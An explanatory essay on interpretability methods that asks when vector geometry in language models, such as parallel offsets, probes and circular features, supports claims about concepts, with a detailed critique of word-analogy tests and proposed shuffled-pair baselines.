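# When geometric regularities in representations justify claims about a model's concepts

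## What is inferred when vectors are read as concepts

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Software first splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), and the model assigns each token a fixed list of numbers, or vector, called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and transforms the result, so its output vector, called the hidden state, depends on the context as well as the token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". The model predicts the next word using only the last layer's hidden state for "in", so that vector must contain whatever information about "New" and "Orleans" makes "Louisiana" likely.

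The numbers in a model's vectors are set by training, and no engineer decides what they stand for. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, therefore have to work out afterwards what the vectors encode. One popular way is to look at their geometry. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that in an early neural language model the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". One could infer from this that the model had a concept of gender and represented it as a single direction. Later papers have drawn similar conclusions about truth, sentiment, place and time in much larger models.

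### From vectors to directions

Most of the evidence consists of angles between vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for opposite ones. In a toy model with two numbers per word, suppose France is (1, 1), Paris (4, 5), Poland (2, 0) and Warsaw (6, 3). Subtracting France from Paris gives the offset (3, 4), and subtracting Poland from Warsaw gives (4, 3). Both offsets have length 5, and the products of their matching entries add up to 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The arithmetic is the same for real hidden states, which have thousands of entries.

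A feature direction is a direction that researchers take to stand for a concept. They have three common ways of finding one.

The simplest method for finding a concept's vector is to take the difference of means, which is the average hidden state for inputs that have the property (true statements, say) minus the average for inputs that lack it.

A linear probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to predict a label from the model's hidden state and then test on inputs it has not seen. It gives each entry of the hidden state a weight, and the list of weights is a vector. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, points out that the test score depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as on the model.

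A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) describe in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, training minimises

‖x − D·ReLU(Ex)‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in ReLU(Ex)),

where x is the hidden state, E a matrix that turns it into a long list of coefficients, ReLU the operation that sets negative numbers to zero, and D the matrix whose columns are the dictionary directions. The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction, and the λ term penalises the use of many directions at once. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each direction and give it a name.

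All these procedures return a list of numbers of the same length, but the results aren't interchangeable, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Suppose a difference of means and a probe are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. If we multiply the first entry of every hidden state by ten, the difference of means becomes (10, 1), and the probe must become (0.1, 1) to give every input the same score as before. Their cosine is now about 0.2, although the probe separates the inputs exactly as well. Centring the toy model's four words by subtracting their mean lowers the cosine between Paris and Warsaw from 0.91 to 0.51, while the offsets stay the same. An angle therefore depends on the choice of scale and origin as well as on the vectors, so a claim that rests on angles needs a reason for that choice.

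### The regularities and the hypothesis behind them

Five kinds of pattern do most of the work in this literature.

- Parallel offsets: the differences between paired words (country and capital, man and woman) have a cosine near 1, and researchers infer that one direction encodes the relation.
- Opposite directions: two feature directions have a cosine near −1, which suggests that the model treats the concepts as contraries.
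- Right angles: a cosine near 0 suggests that the model can vary one concept without touching the other, as with gender and the language a word is in.
- Clusters: vectors for similar things lie close together. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives "country", "town" and "city" as one group and "income", "payment" and "costs" as another.
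- Circles: Engels and colleagues found the days of the week in order around a ring in GPT-2, a model from 2019, and in the later Mistral 7B.

Most of these readings rely on the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) expresses it as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where h is the hidden state and each term is the vector a network gives to one of the concepts C₁ to Cₙ. Engels and colleagues separate two parts of the hypothesis as people have usually held it: every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and a hidden state is a sum of a few such representations. Their rings are evidence against the first part, since a single line can't hold seven days in a cycle, but they are consistent with a hidden state being a sum of representations.

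Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, that all features networks use are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong version almost certainly false for current architectures, and finds good evidence that straight directions approximate some human-interpretable features. The weak version cannot be refuted, because anyone who meets a counterexample can reply that this feature was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset.

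Whether a linear probe finds a feature can depend on how the researcher defines that feature. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes trained to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth layer. A researcher who had tried only black and white might have reported that the model did not represent the board linearly.

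### Four claims of rising strength

"The model represents the days of the week as a circle" can mean at least four things.

The pattern claim is that the vectors form a certain shape, here a ring with the seven points in order. The claim is only about numbers, and measurement can show whether it is true.

The information claim is that an observer can learn something about the concept from the hidden state. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes this precise with mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about a property Z before one sees the hidden state h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A yes-or-no property with even odds has one bit of uncertainty, so if 0.2 bits remain once the hidden state is known, the hidden state carries 0.8 bits about the property. If a probe does well on new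 inputs, the hidden state must carry at least a certain amount of information about the property. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is missing, because a better probe might succeed.

The use claim is that the model's computation draws on that information. Probes cannot establish this, because a probe is external to the model and the later layers may not use the information it finds. Harding's counterfactual test is to reduce the information in the hidden state, leave everything else in it unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse. Reducing the information is hard because nobody knows how the later layers decode it, so the intervention has to work against every plausible decoder. It is also hard to leave everything else unchanged, because one hidden state carries many properties. In "The man with the children ___ at us", erasing whether the nouns are singular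 or plural might also damage the model's record of which noun is the subject. If the output then had the wrong verb form, it would be unclear which loss had caused the error. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction, using the names "formation" and "use", and criticize the literature for often conflating the two.

The organisation claim is the most ambitious. It holds that the model's concepts are related to one another as the pattern shows. For the days of the week, this means that the model uses the ring itself, treating Sunday as next to Monday and a step around the circle as a day. The philosophical literature is most useful here, because philosophers have argued for decades about when a likeness between an inner structure and an outer one amounts to representation. Williams answers that likeness alone does very little to establish representation, because structural correspondences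 are easy to find. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which neurons differ slightly in colour and someone finds a mapping on which their hues mirror some relation among objects in the room. Nobody would say that the hues represent that relation, because nothing in the brain responds to them.

Williams asks two questions of any such correspondence: whether later processing is causally sensitive to the inner relation, and whether the system succeeds at its tasks because the inner relation matches the outer one. Answering the first takes more than changing one hidden state and seeing the output change. That result shows that the hidden state matters, but the organisation claim depends on whether its distance from, or angle to, other hidden states matters. Engels and colleagues come closer than most to testing this, since they gave models calendar arithmetic to do and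 intervened on the circles themselves.

Philosophers differ over what a state must do, beyond carrying information, to count as a representation. Harding requires that it be capable of misrepresenting, so that an error in it can explain a failure. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) drops this condition. It requires that the state carry information about a feature, that the system be able to exploit that information, that doing so enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state play a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman argues that a map of Toronto on which only the highways are right will still serve a driver who stays on the highways, so success does not always require accuracy. The map also carries information about the ink it was printed with, but it does not represent the ink, because no one uses that information to navigate. The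 dispute matters less here than the requirement all these accounts share, that the system use the information.

Some concepts have further requirements. For a state to count as a belief, Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy on questions where the model should know the answer, coherence (a statement and its negation should not both come out true), uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. A state can meet these requirements to different degrees. For example, a direction that separates true from false sentences about cities but fails on sentences about numbers only partly meets them.

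### When a pattern is evidence

A pattern supports one of these claims to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if a rival explanation is true. The odds of the claim against the rival after seeing the pattern equal the prior odds multiplied by P(pattern | claim) / P(pattern | rival). Suppose, with invented numbers, that parallel offsets would appear with probability 0.95 if the model encoded a relation and 0.90 if it did not. The ratio would be about 1.06, so finding them would be almost no evidence that the model encodes the relation. If the second probability were 0.05, the ratio would be 19. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar approach, inferring explanations of a network from data and testing them against explicit alternatives.

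Five rivals come up again and again.

- Extraction procedure: the method that produced the directions would arrange them this way whatever the model had learned.
- Dimension: in a space of thousands of dimensions almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, which is why *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* calls some published orthogonality results trivially true.
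- Surface properties: the words differ in frequency, length or spelling as well as in the concept.
- Category membership: countries lie in one region and capitals in another, so even wrong pairs have similar offsets (in the toy model, France to Warsaw and Poland to Paris have a cosine of 0.69).
- Co-occurrence: the pattern copies how often words appear near each other in text.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle of months to the fact that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. This explanation doesn't undermine the claim that the vectors carry information about the months, and a model may well use a circle it acquired this way. But if the statistics of text produce a circle whether or not the model uses it, finding one is weak evidence that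 the model computes with months as a cycle.

A confound is a property other than the concept that could produce the same pattern. Herrmann and Levinstein give an example from their earlier work. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) had trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, on data that included "Paris is the capital of France" but no sentences with "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even when the probes had seen other negated sentences in training. The probes had found something that matched truth on the original sentences but not on the new ones. Other confounds are harder to remove, because sentences with a settled truth value also tend to be easy to verify online, and most people believe the true ones.

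A null model is a way to find out what the geometry would look like if the claimed structure were absent. *The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions using the standard analysis of the day. The equivalent for a language model is to run the whole analysis on a network with random weights. The paper did this for BERT, a model from 2018, with probes for whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomised copies.

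The same paper repeated a well-known test in which linear probes predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, probes on the raw embeddings explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing the embeddings through randomised layers lowered the figure to about 38%. The trained model's final layers were clearly above that baseline, so the model does add spatial structure, though less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

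The null has to fit the claim. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses two nulls. To test whether a hidden state carries information about a condition, it shuffles only the labels. To test whether the same coding direction recurs across conditions, it shuffles the order of the vector entries separately within each condition, which preserves the statistics of the entries but destroys any shared direction. In both tests, the researcher repeats the shuffle many times and counts how often the shuffled result equals or exceeds the real one. With B repetitions, the p-value is (1 + that count) / (B + 1), so twenty repetitions can give a p-value as low as 0.048.

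A low p-value rules out only one alternative explanation. Lee and colleagues raise this objection to statistical tests of the linear representation hypothesis, arguing that rejecting a bell-shaped distribution for the vectors does not show that they encode concepts as directions. A pattern stronger than those found with random weights may still come from word frequency, and one that remains after controlling for frequency may reflect only which words are countries and which are capitals.

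## Word analogy tests and the excluded answers

The most familiar evidence for parallel offsets comes from a word analogy test. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) presented two small networks that learn one embedding per word from the words around it in text, a method now known as word2vec. To test the embeddings, they compiled 19,544 analogy questions, such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?", and answered them with vector arithmetic. For "man is to woman as king is to what?", a program takes the vector for "king", subtracts the vector for "man", adds the vector for "woman" and looks for the word with the nearest vector, which should be "queen".

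In general the question is a : a\* :: b : ?, and the expected answer is b\*. The program returns

x\* = argmax cos(x, a\* − a + b), over every word x in the vocabulary except a, a\* and b,

where argmax stands for the word that gives the highest value. The questions cover 14 relations, five of them about meaning (capitals, currencies, family words) and nine about grammar (plurals, past tenses, comparatives). Only an exact match counts, so a synonym of the right answer is an error.

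The exception at the end of the formula, which discards the question's own words from the search, appears only in a parenthesis in the 2013 paper, but it matters a great deal. In the toy model, France is at (1, 1), Paris at (4, 5), Poland at (2, 0) and Warsaw at (6, 3). The usual practice is to scale every vector to length 1 first, after which the two country-to-capital offsets have a cosine of 0.82. Paris − France + Poland is then about (0.92, 0.07). The nearest word is Poland, at a cosine of 0.997, and Warsaw is second at 0.93. The test counts Warsaw as the answer only because the rule excludes Poland. In this four-word vocabulary, the rule leaves Warsaw as the only candidate. A real vocabulary has many thousands of words, but few of them are close to b, so the rule can have much the same effect.

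One defence of the rule is that no sensible person would answer the question with "king" either. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, grants this in a footnote. He replies that a person who rules out "king" is using a heuristic about the task, and that once a program has the same heuristic built in, its success is weaker evidence of how the vectors are arranged.

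### Three similarities in one score

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that for vectors of length 1 the search is equivalent to maximising

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a\*).

So the winning word is similar to b and a\* and dissimilar to a, but a single one of these three terms can decide the winner. Their example is "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", which the program answers with Mosul instead of Iraq. Iraq is only slightly more similar to England than Mosul is (0.153 against 0.130), while Mosul is much more similar to Baghdad (0.755 against 0.631). The Baghdad term therefore outweighs the terms meant to express the relation. Multiplying and dividing the similarities instead of adding and subtracting them corrects this case and raised accuracy on the 2013 questions from 63% to 67%.

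They also tried a search that uses only the direction of the offset, looking for the x that maximises cos(x − b, a\* − a). This is closer to what people mean when they say that a relation is a direction. Its accuracy was 15% on the 2013 questions and 9% on a second set of 8,000 grammar questions, compared with 63% and 54% for the standard method. They suggest that a search from "king" in the "woman minus man" direction will find something feminine, but not necessarily royal. In a third test, the program only had to rank a given set of word pairs that were already related. There the direction search did better than the standard method, 45% to 38%. Offsets therefore do seem to carry some information about relations, but much of the standard method's accuracy in the open-vocabulary test comes from favouring words close to b.

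### Linzen's baselines

Linzen set out to measure how much the offset contributes to correct answers. If a word and its plural are always neighbours, a program can answer plural questions by returning the nearest neighbour of b, without using the offset. He therefore ran several procedures that ignore or misuse the offset, excluding the question words as usual.

| Procedure | What it returns | What a good score would suggest |
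|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | the word nearest to b | b\* is simply b's closest neighbour |
| Ignoring a | the word nearest to a\* + b | b\* lies between a\* and b |
| Opposite direction | the word nearest to b − (a\* − a) | b has so few neighbours that even the wrong offset leads to b\* |
| Reversed question | the standard answer to a\* : a :: b\* : ? | the same score as before, if the test measures only the offset |

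He applied them to the 14 categories of the 2013 test, using three word2vec embeddings. All three were trained on the same text, a web corpus plus the English Wikipedia, and differed only in whether two, five or ten words on each side counted as a word's context.

He also ran the formula with no exclusions. The nearest word was b in 93% of cases, a\* in 5%, and a in none, so at most 2% of the answers were correct.

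With the exclusions back in place, the standard method beat the baselines in every category, but by very different margins. For plurals, the nearest neighbour of b was the right answer 70% of the time, and moving in the opposite direction still gave the right answer 45% of the time. A high score on plurals is therefore evidence that "banana" is close to "bananas", but almost no evidence for a plural direction. The baselines did poorly on the step from adjective to superlative ("bad" to "worst"), so the offset must have contributed something there.

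The averages over the 14 categories also show that the embedding with the best score does not necessarily have the best evidence for offsets. The baseline figures here follow from the margins Linzen reports.

| Words of context on each side | Standard method | Ignoring a | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .53 | .12 | .11 |
| 5 | .60 | .31 | .24 |
| 10 | .58 | .32 | .25 |

The embedding with two words of context has the lowest accuracy in the first column, yet the baselines explain least of it.

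Reversing the questions lowered accuracy by 11 points on average. A reversed question uses the same two offsets with their signs changed, so a pure test of parallel offsets should give the same score. Reversal does change the neighbourhood in which the search ends up. Across categories, the change in the standard method's accuracy had a correlation of .72 with the change in the nearest-neighbour baseline's, as one would expect if both depend on which words are nearby.

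The largest fall was in the category of US cities and their states, from .69 to .17. Linzen attributes it to many cities sharing a state, which makes the offsets from different cities to their states unlikely to be the same. The scoring may also explain part of the fall. The test set has both Sacramento and Stockton, so "Illinois is to Chicago as California is to what?" has at least two true answers, but each question accepts only one. Multiple true answers can't fully explain the effect of reversal, though, because the score for well-known capitals, where each country has one answer, also fell from .90 to .53.

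### Letting the question words back in

Linzen's results might have been peculiar to his embeddings, but others have repeated the unrestricted search with different ones. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, used GloVe, an embedding method from 2014. With 300-dimensional vectors, allowing the question words as answers reduced accuracy from 72% to 19% on the 2013 questions and from 62% to 12% on the grammar set. Going from 50 to 300 dimensions raised accuracy on the 2013 questions from 46% to 72% when the question words were excluded, but lowered it from 30% to 19% when they were allowed. Someone choosing between these two sizes by analogy score would therefore pick 300 dimensions under the usual exclusion rule and 50 without it, yet few papers discuss the rule.

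Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used a larger and harder test, with 98,000 questions on 40 relations. Without exclusions, the method again usually returned b, and it returned b\* about as rarely as a. With exclusions, the method was more accurate the closer b\* was to b. It was right on 59% of questions about inflection ("follow" to "follows"), 26% about encyclopedic facts and 8% about derived words ("home" to "homeless"). Within-pair similarity, which is how close the two words in a pair are whatever their relation, explains much of this ordering, since forms of the same verb occur in similar contexts.

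They also point out that exclusion makes some questions impossible to answer correctly. In "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the right answer is "white", which the rule forbids. The same problem arises with relations such as country to language or animal to shelter whenever two pairs share an answer. Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier (2017), in *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain*, argue that the standard method's assumptions about analogies often fail. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey of the field, lists the dependence on closeness and the tendency to return a word from the question as known problems.

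Offsets can fail the unrestricted test without being random. For vectors of length 1, b\* is nearer to the landing point than b only if the cosine between the two offsets exceeds the length of b\* − b divided by twice the length of a\* − a. If the offsets are equally long, their cosine must be above 0.5, which means an angle of less than 60 degrees. In 300 dimensions, unrelated directions rarely have a cosine above 0.2, so equally long offsets with a cosine of 0.4 would have quite similar directions and still fail every time. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) splits the score into parts and similarly concludes that real offsets are not similar enough to support the arithmetic, though they may still have something in common.

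### "Man is to doctor as woman is to nurse"

The exclusion rule had its most public consequences in work on gender bias. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined a word2vec embedding of Google News articles. The embedding completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", and "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse". They warned that a search engine using such vectors might rank a page by a computer scientist called John above an otherwise identical page by one called Mary.

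Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, looked at the code behind such results and found that it could not have returned "doctor". The arithmetic for this question is doctor − man + woman, "doctor" is one of the question words, and the program strikes it out. When they changed the code to allow question words, the same embedding gave these answers:

| Question | Question words excluded | Question words allowed |
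|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The same change cut the embedding's accuracy on the 2013 questions from .74 to .21. Nissim and colleagues argue that if the unbiased answer is "doctor" and the program excludes it, its absence shouldn't count as evidence that the embedding is biased.

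That is right, but the results in the right-hand column don't show that the embedding is unbiased either. An unrestricted search nearly always returns one of the words in the question, so it would probably return "doctor" even if the vector for "doctor" leaned heavily towards "man". Neither version of the test measures bias well. It is simpler to compare how similar "doctor" is to "he" and to "she", without a search. Bolukbasi and colleagues also did something like this when they ranked occupations along the direction from "he" to "she". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the "he" end. That ranking doesn't use the exclusion rule, and Nissim and colleagues accept that word embeddings contain human biases.

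Bolukbasi and colleagues also generated analogies from "she" and "he" alone. This second method scores every pair of words (x, y) no more than a distance of 1 apart by cos(she − he, x − y), so the researcher doesn't choose "doctor". Ten crowd workers then judged whether each resulting pair reflected a stereotype. But the formula itself excludes repeated words, because a pair made of the same word twice has an offset of zero and gets a score of zero. "She is to doctor as he is to doctor" therefore can't rank first here either.

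The answers also depend on settings that readers seldom see, so a researcher could reach different conclusions about the same embedding by changing them. Bolukbasi and colleagues started from the 50,000 most frequent words, which excluded "gynecologist", at number 51,839. Nissim and colleagues varied the vocabulary size and the distance limit for "man is to doctor as woman is to". The answer was "midwife" with the original settings, "nurse" with 10,000 words, "gynecologist" with 100,000 words, and "doctors" with the original vocabulary and a slightly tighter distance limit.

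### Vector arithmetic in hidden states

A token's hidden state changes with its context, so the arithmetic needs adapting for language models. The two studies below adapted it in different ways, and both avoided the worst fault of the original test.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, worked mainly with GPT2-Medium, a 24-layer model from 2019. Each layer adds two vectors to the hidden state, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a feedforward network, which transforms what is already there. Applying the model's output step to the hidden state at each layer shows which token the model would produce if it stopped there. When the prompt gave one worked example and then asked for the capital of Poland, the top token was "Poland" for several layers and became "Warsaw" at layer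 19.

They saved the vector that the feedforward network had added at that layer, then ran the model on an unrelated prompt, a nonsense string that repeats "table mug free China". The model would normally predict "China" next, and nothing in the prompt suggests a capital city. When they replaced the outputs of the last few feedforward networks with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across the whole set of countries, the capital city became the top prediction 21% of the time. The success rate was 54% for a vector that capitalises words and 8% for one that turns verbs into the past tense.

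These numbers are lower than the 70-odd percent of the classic test, but this test is harder because any token in the vocabulary could rank first, including the input word. When the method failed, the input word usually stayed in first place. The main comparison was with the model's ordinary run, which is a reasonable counterpart to Linzen's nearest-neighbour baseline because it shows where the answer ranks before the vector is added. The capital already ranked about tenth in that run, and adding the vector moved it up to about third. So closeness explains part of the result here too, and the added vector explains the rise.

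Replacing a network's output also removes whatever the network would have done, and that removal alone might change the ranking. Merullo and colleagues checked this separately for capitalisation. On a task where the answer needed a capital letter, the model got 41% right when intact and 4.5% with the top third of its feedforward networks removed. Putting the saved vector in their place raised accuracy to 29.5%, while subtracting it reduced accuracy to zero. This is much better evidence that the direction matters than Linzen's plurals, which could still be found after a step in the wrong direction.

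The mechanism did not appear in relations where several inputs share an answer, such as countries and their official languages. Results were also mostly negative for plural nouns, although that relation is one-to-one. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the capitalising vector worked well but the other two worked only weakly.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, stayed closer to the 2013 test. They gave Llama-2-7b short phrases such as "She travelled to Athens", saved the hidden state of the last token, and checked whether Athens − Greece + China was nearest to Beijing. This worked 47% of the time on raw hidden states. They suspected that spelling, capital letters and other details interfered, since a hidden state has to hold those too.

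Feucht and colleagues filtered them out using attention heads, the parts of the attention step that copy information from earlier tokens. Earlier work had found "concept" heads that copy a word's meaning and "token" heads that copy its exact form. Each head has a matrix that determines what it passes on. Feucht and colleagues added up the matrices of the 80 strongest concept heads, multiplied every hidden state by the sum, and repeated the arithmetic. Accuracy rose to 80%. For capitals, this matched the accuracy of the model's own answers after five worked examples. Using token heads similarly helped with spelling changes such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

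The search seems to have allowed the question words, since on some grammatical tasks the wrong answers were often words from the question. This is a strength because, when b is eligible, a program that returned the word nearest to b would return b itself and score zero. The offset must therefore have moved the vector far enough that "China" was no longer the nearest word. The comparisons were with raw hidden states, the summed matrices of all attention heads, and guessing, and there was no reversed question.

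The test is weak because its list of candidates held only the words of the task. The 2013 set has 23 pairs of well-known countries and capitals, so there were about 46 possible answers. Mosul, the wrong answer that Levy and Goldberg's program gave, would not be on such a list, and neither would Shanghai. The test can return Beijing as long as the offset leads from countries in general to capitals in general and Beijing is the capital closest to China. The gain from 47% to 80% suggests that the concept heads isolate something about meaning, but it may not be a relation between each country and its own capital.

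### Lists of nearest tokens

Interpretability researchers have a related habit of explaining a feature direction by listing the tokens whose vectors lie closest to it. This involves no analogy question, but the problem of excluded answers can still arise, depending on how the researcher got the direction.

If a direction is an offset between word vectors, the words nearest to it tend to include words used to compute it. Suppose "man" and "woman" have vectors of length 1 and a cosine of 0.5. The offset woman − man has a cosine of 0.5 with "woman", far higher than an unrelated word would have. A list of nearest words headed by "woman", "women" and "she" would look like the discovery of a gender direction, although the first entry follows from the arithmetic and the others could appear because they are neighbours of the first. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect. Deleting the input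 words from the list hides it, much as the exclusion rule does, but leaves their neighbours in place.

The input can dominate in the same way when a hidden state is read out. Merullo and colleagues list the nearest token at each layer, and "Poland" comes up before "Warsaw" does. The first twelve layers gave nonsense. When the researchers asked for Poland's capital without a worked example, the top token was mostly "A" or "The", and it was "Poland" in only four of the 24 layers. A search for the nearest token always returns something, so readers need to see the uninformative and nonsensical entries to judge the meaningful ones.

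Choosing from a list of answers is the larger danger. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious bias, which reported that "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". The query had accidentally been reversed, and the program had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". The researchers had read through the top answers and recognised the bias they were looking for. They corrected the mistake, but some of the words reported in a later version were far down the list. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the results, one of these words, "warzone", ranked 7,172nd on average.

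A remedy similar to Linzen's would be to print the top of the list in full, with the cosines, next to the lists for the opposite direction and for a direction computed in the same way from shuffled labels. A theme in the real list is not evidence if readers can find one just as easily in the shuffled list.

### What a retrieval score can support

A high score with the question words excluded supports the claim that b\* is among the words closest to the landing point. To support the further claim that the offsets are parallel, the score has to beat the baselines in each category, since an average can hide a case like plurals. Linzen recommended that anyone using the test should report at least the nearest-neighbour baseline.

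Even then, a single offset may not represent the relation. Rogers and colleagues tested for "remarry" ten times, starting from "marry" and using ten different pairs with the prefix "re-". Only "apply is to reapply" led to the right word. "Tell is to retell" gave "betrothed", "acquire is to reacquire" gave "fiancée", and the others gave "eloped", "marries" or "marrying". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same each time, so it cannot explain why only one pair worked, and the offsets themselves must differ.

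A low score is limited evidence that an embedding lacks information about a relation. Rogers and colleagues compared vector arithmetic with a method that learns from many examples at once, by training a classifier to recognise the target class ("sister", "wife", "woman") and then picking the word in that class most similar to "king". This method scored considerably higher, and allowing the question words as answers did not change its score. The embedding therefore held information that the arithmetic did not extract.

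The success of that method also casts doubt on what the high scores show. The method never uses the offset of an individual pair. It finds "queen" using only information about which words are for women and which words are near "king", and a program could get from China to Beijing in the same way. If that is all the arithmetic does, then an offset from a wrong pair, such as Rome minus Greece, should take China to Beijing about as well as Athens minus Greece does. A score computed only from correct pairs doesn't test this.

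## Comparing true word pairs with shuffled pairs

Given the problems with the analogy test, embeddings may not encode relations as offsets, or they may do so while the test measures something else. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar argue for the second possibility in *Analogies minus analogy test*. They analyze the test algebraically, then replace it with a comparison between true pairs, such as France and Paris, and shuffled pairs of the same words, such as France and Beijing. If the embedding encodes which capital belongs to which country, the offsets within true pairs should be more parallel than those within shuffled pairs.

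### Splitting the analogy score

For the question a : a\* :: b : b\*, let p be the offset a\* − a and q the offset b\* − b. The test depends on how similar b + p is to b\*. Leaving vector lengths aside, that similarity is the dot product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries). Because b\* = b + q, it splits into three terms:

(b + p) · b\* = b · b\* + p · q + p · b.

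The term b · b\* reflects the similarity within a pair, such as Poland and Warsaw. The term p · q reflects how similar the two offsets are, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The last term, p · b, doesn't contain b\*, so it is the same for every candidate answer and doesn't affect their ranking. In the toy model with Poland at (2, 0), Warsaw at (6, 3) and Paris − France = (3, 4), the three terms are 12, 24 and 6, which add up to 42.

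In that toy model the offset term is the largest. Fournier and colleagues measured the three terms in a real embedding, word2vec trained on Google News. They used the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each and which Rogers and colleagues had also used. The within-pair term was large, and the offset term was positive for every relation but almost always smaller.

This also explains why the search returns b when the rules allow it. The offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. Adding one moves the vector a long way, but in a direction with no words nearby, so b is still the nearest. Earlier critics had suggested instead that the offsets were too short to carry the vector away from b.

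Word-pair offsets can encode a relation even when they fail at analogy arithmetic. Whether a mean cosine of .2 or .3 between offsets is meaningful depends on the mean cosine between offsets of unrelated pairs.

### What two separate classes produce

Suppose an embedding puts three countries at (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1), and their capitals at (5, 1), (5, 0) and (5, −1). Every offset from a country to its own capital is (5, 0), so the mean cosine between offsets is 1.

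If we instead pair the first country with the second capital, the second with the third and the third with the first, the offsets become (5, −1), (5, −1) and (5, 2). The cosines between them are 1, .84 and .84, with a mean of about .89. The offsets are nearly parallel even though every capital is paired with the wrong country. If the capitals were at 50 instead of 5 on the horizontal axis, the mean for the wrong pairs would be .999.

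The offset from a country to a capital is the step from the centre of the countries to the centre of the capitals, plus a remainder specific to the pair. The step is the same for true and shuffled pairs. When the two classes are far apart compared with their spread, the step makes up most of each offset, so all the offsets point roughly the same way. Parallel offsets are therefore good evidence that countries and capitals occupy different regions. For the step to encode the relation "capital of", adding it to the vector for France would also have to give a point closer to Paris than to Beijing.

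### Offset concentration and pairing consistency

Fournier and colleagues propose two scores. Offset concentration is the mean cosine over all pairs of offsets in a relation. For N word pairs with offsets o₁ to o_N, it is

1/(N(N − 1)) × Σ cos(oᵢ, oⱼ), over all i ≠ j.

Pairing consistency compares the true offsets with shuffled ones. The procedure keeps the first word of every pair in place, permutes the second words while avoiding true pairs, and computes the cosines among the resulting offsets. With 50 word pairs, each set has 1,225 cosines. The score is the area under a curve that plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of true cosines above it against the share of shuffled ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true cosine is higher than a randomly chosen shuffled one, counting ties as half. A score of .5 means the two sets are indistinguishable, and 1 means every true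 cosine is higher. The final score is the average over 50 shuffles.

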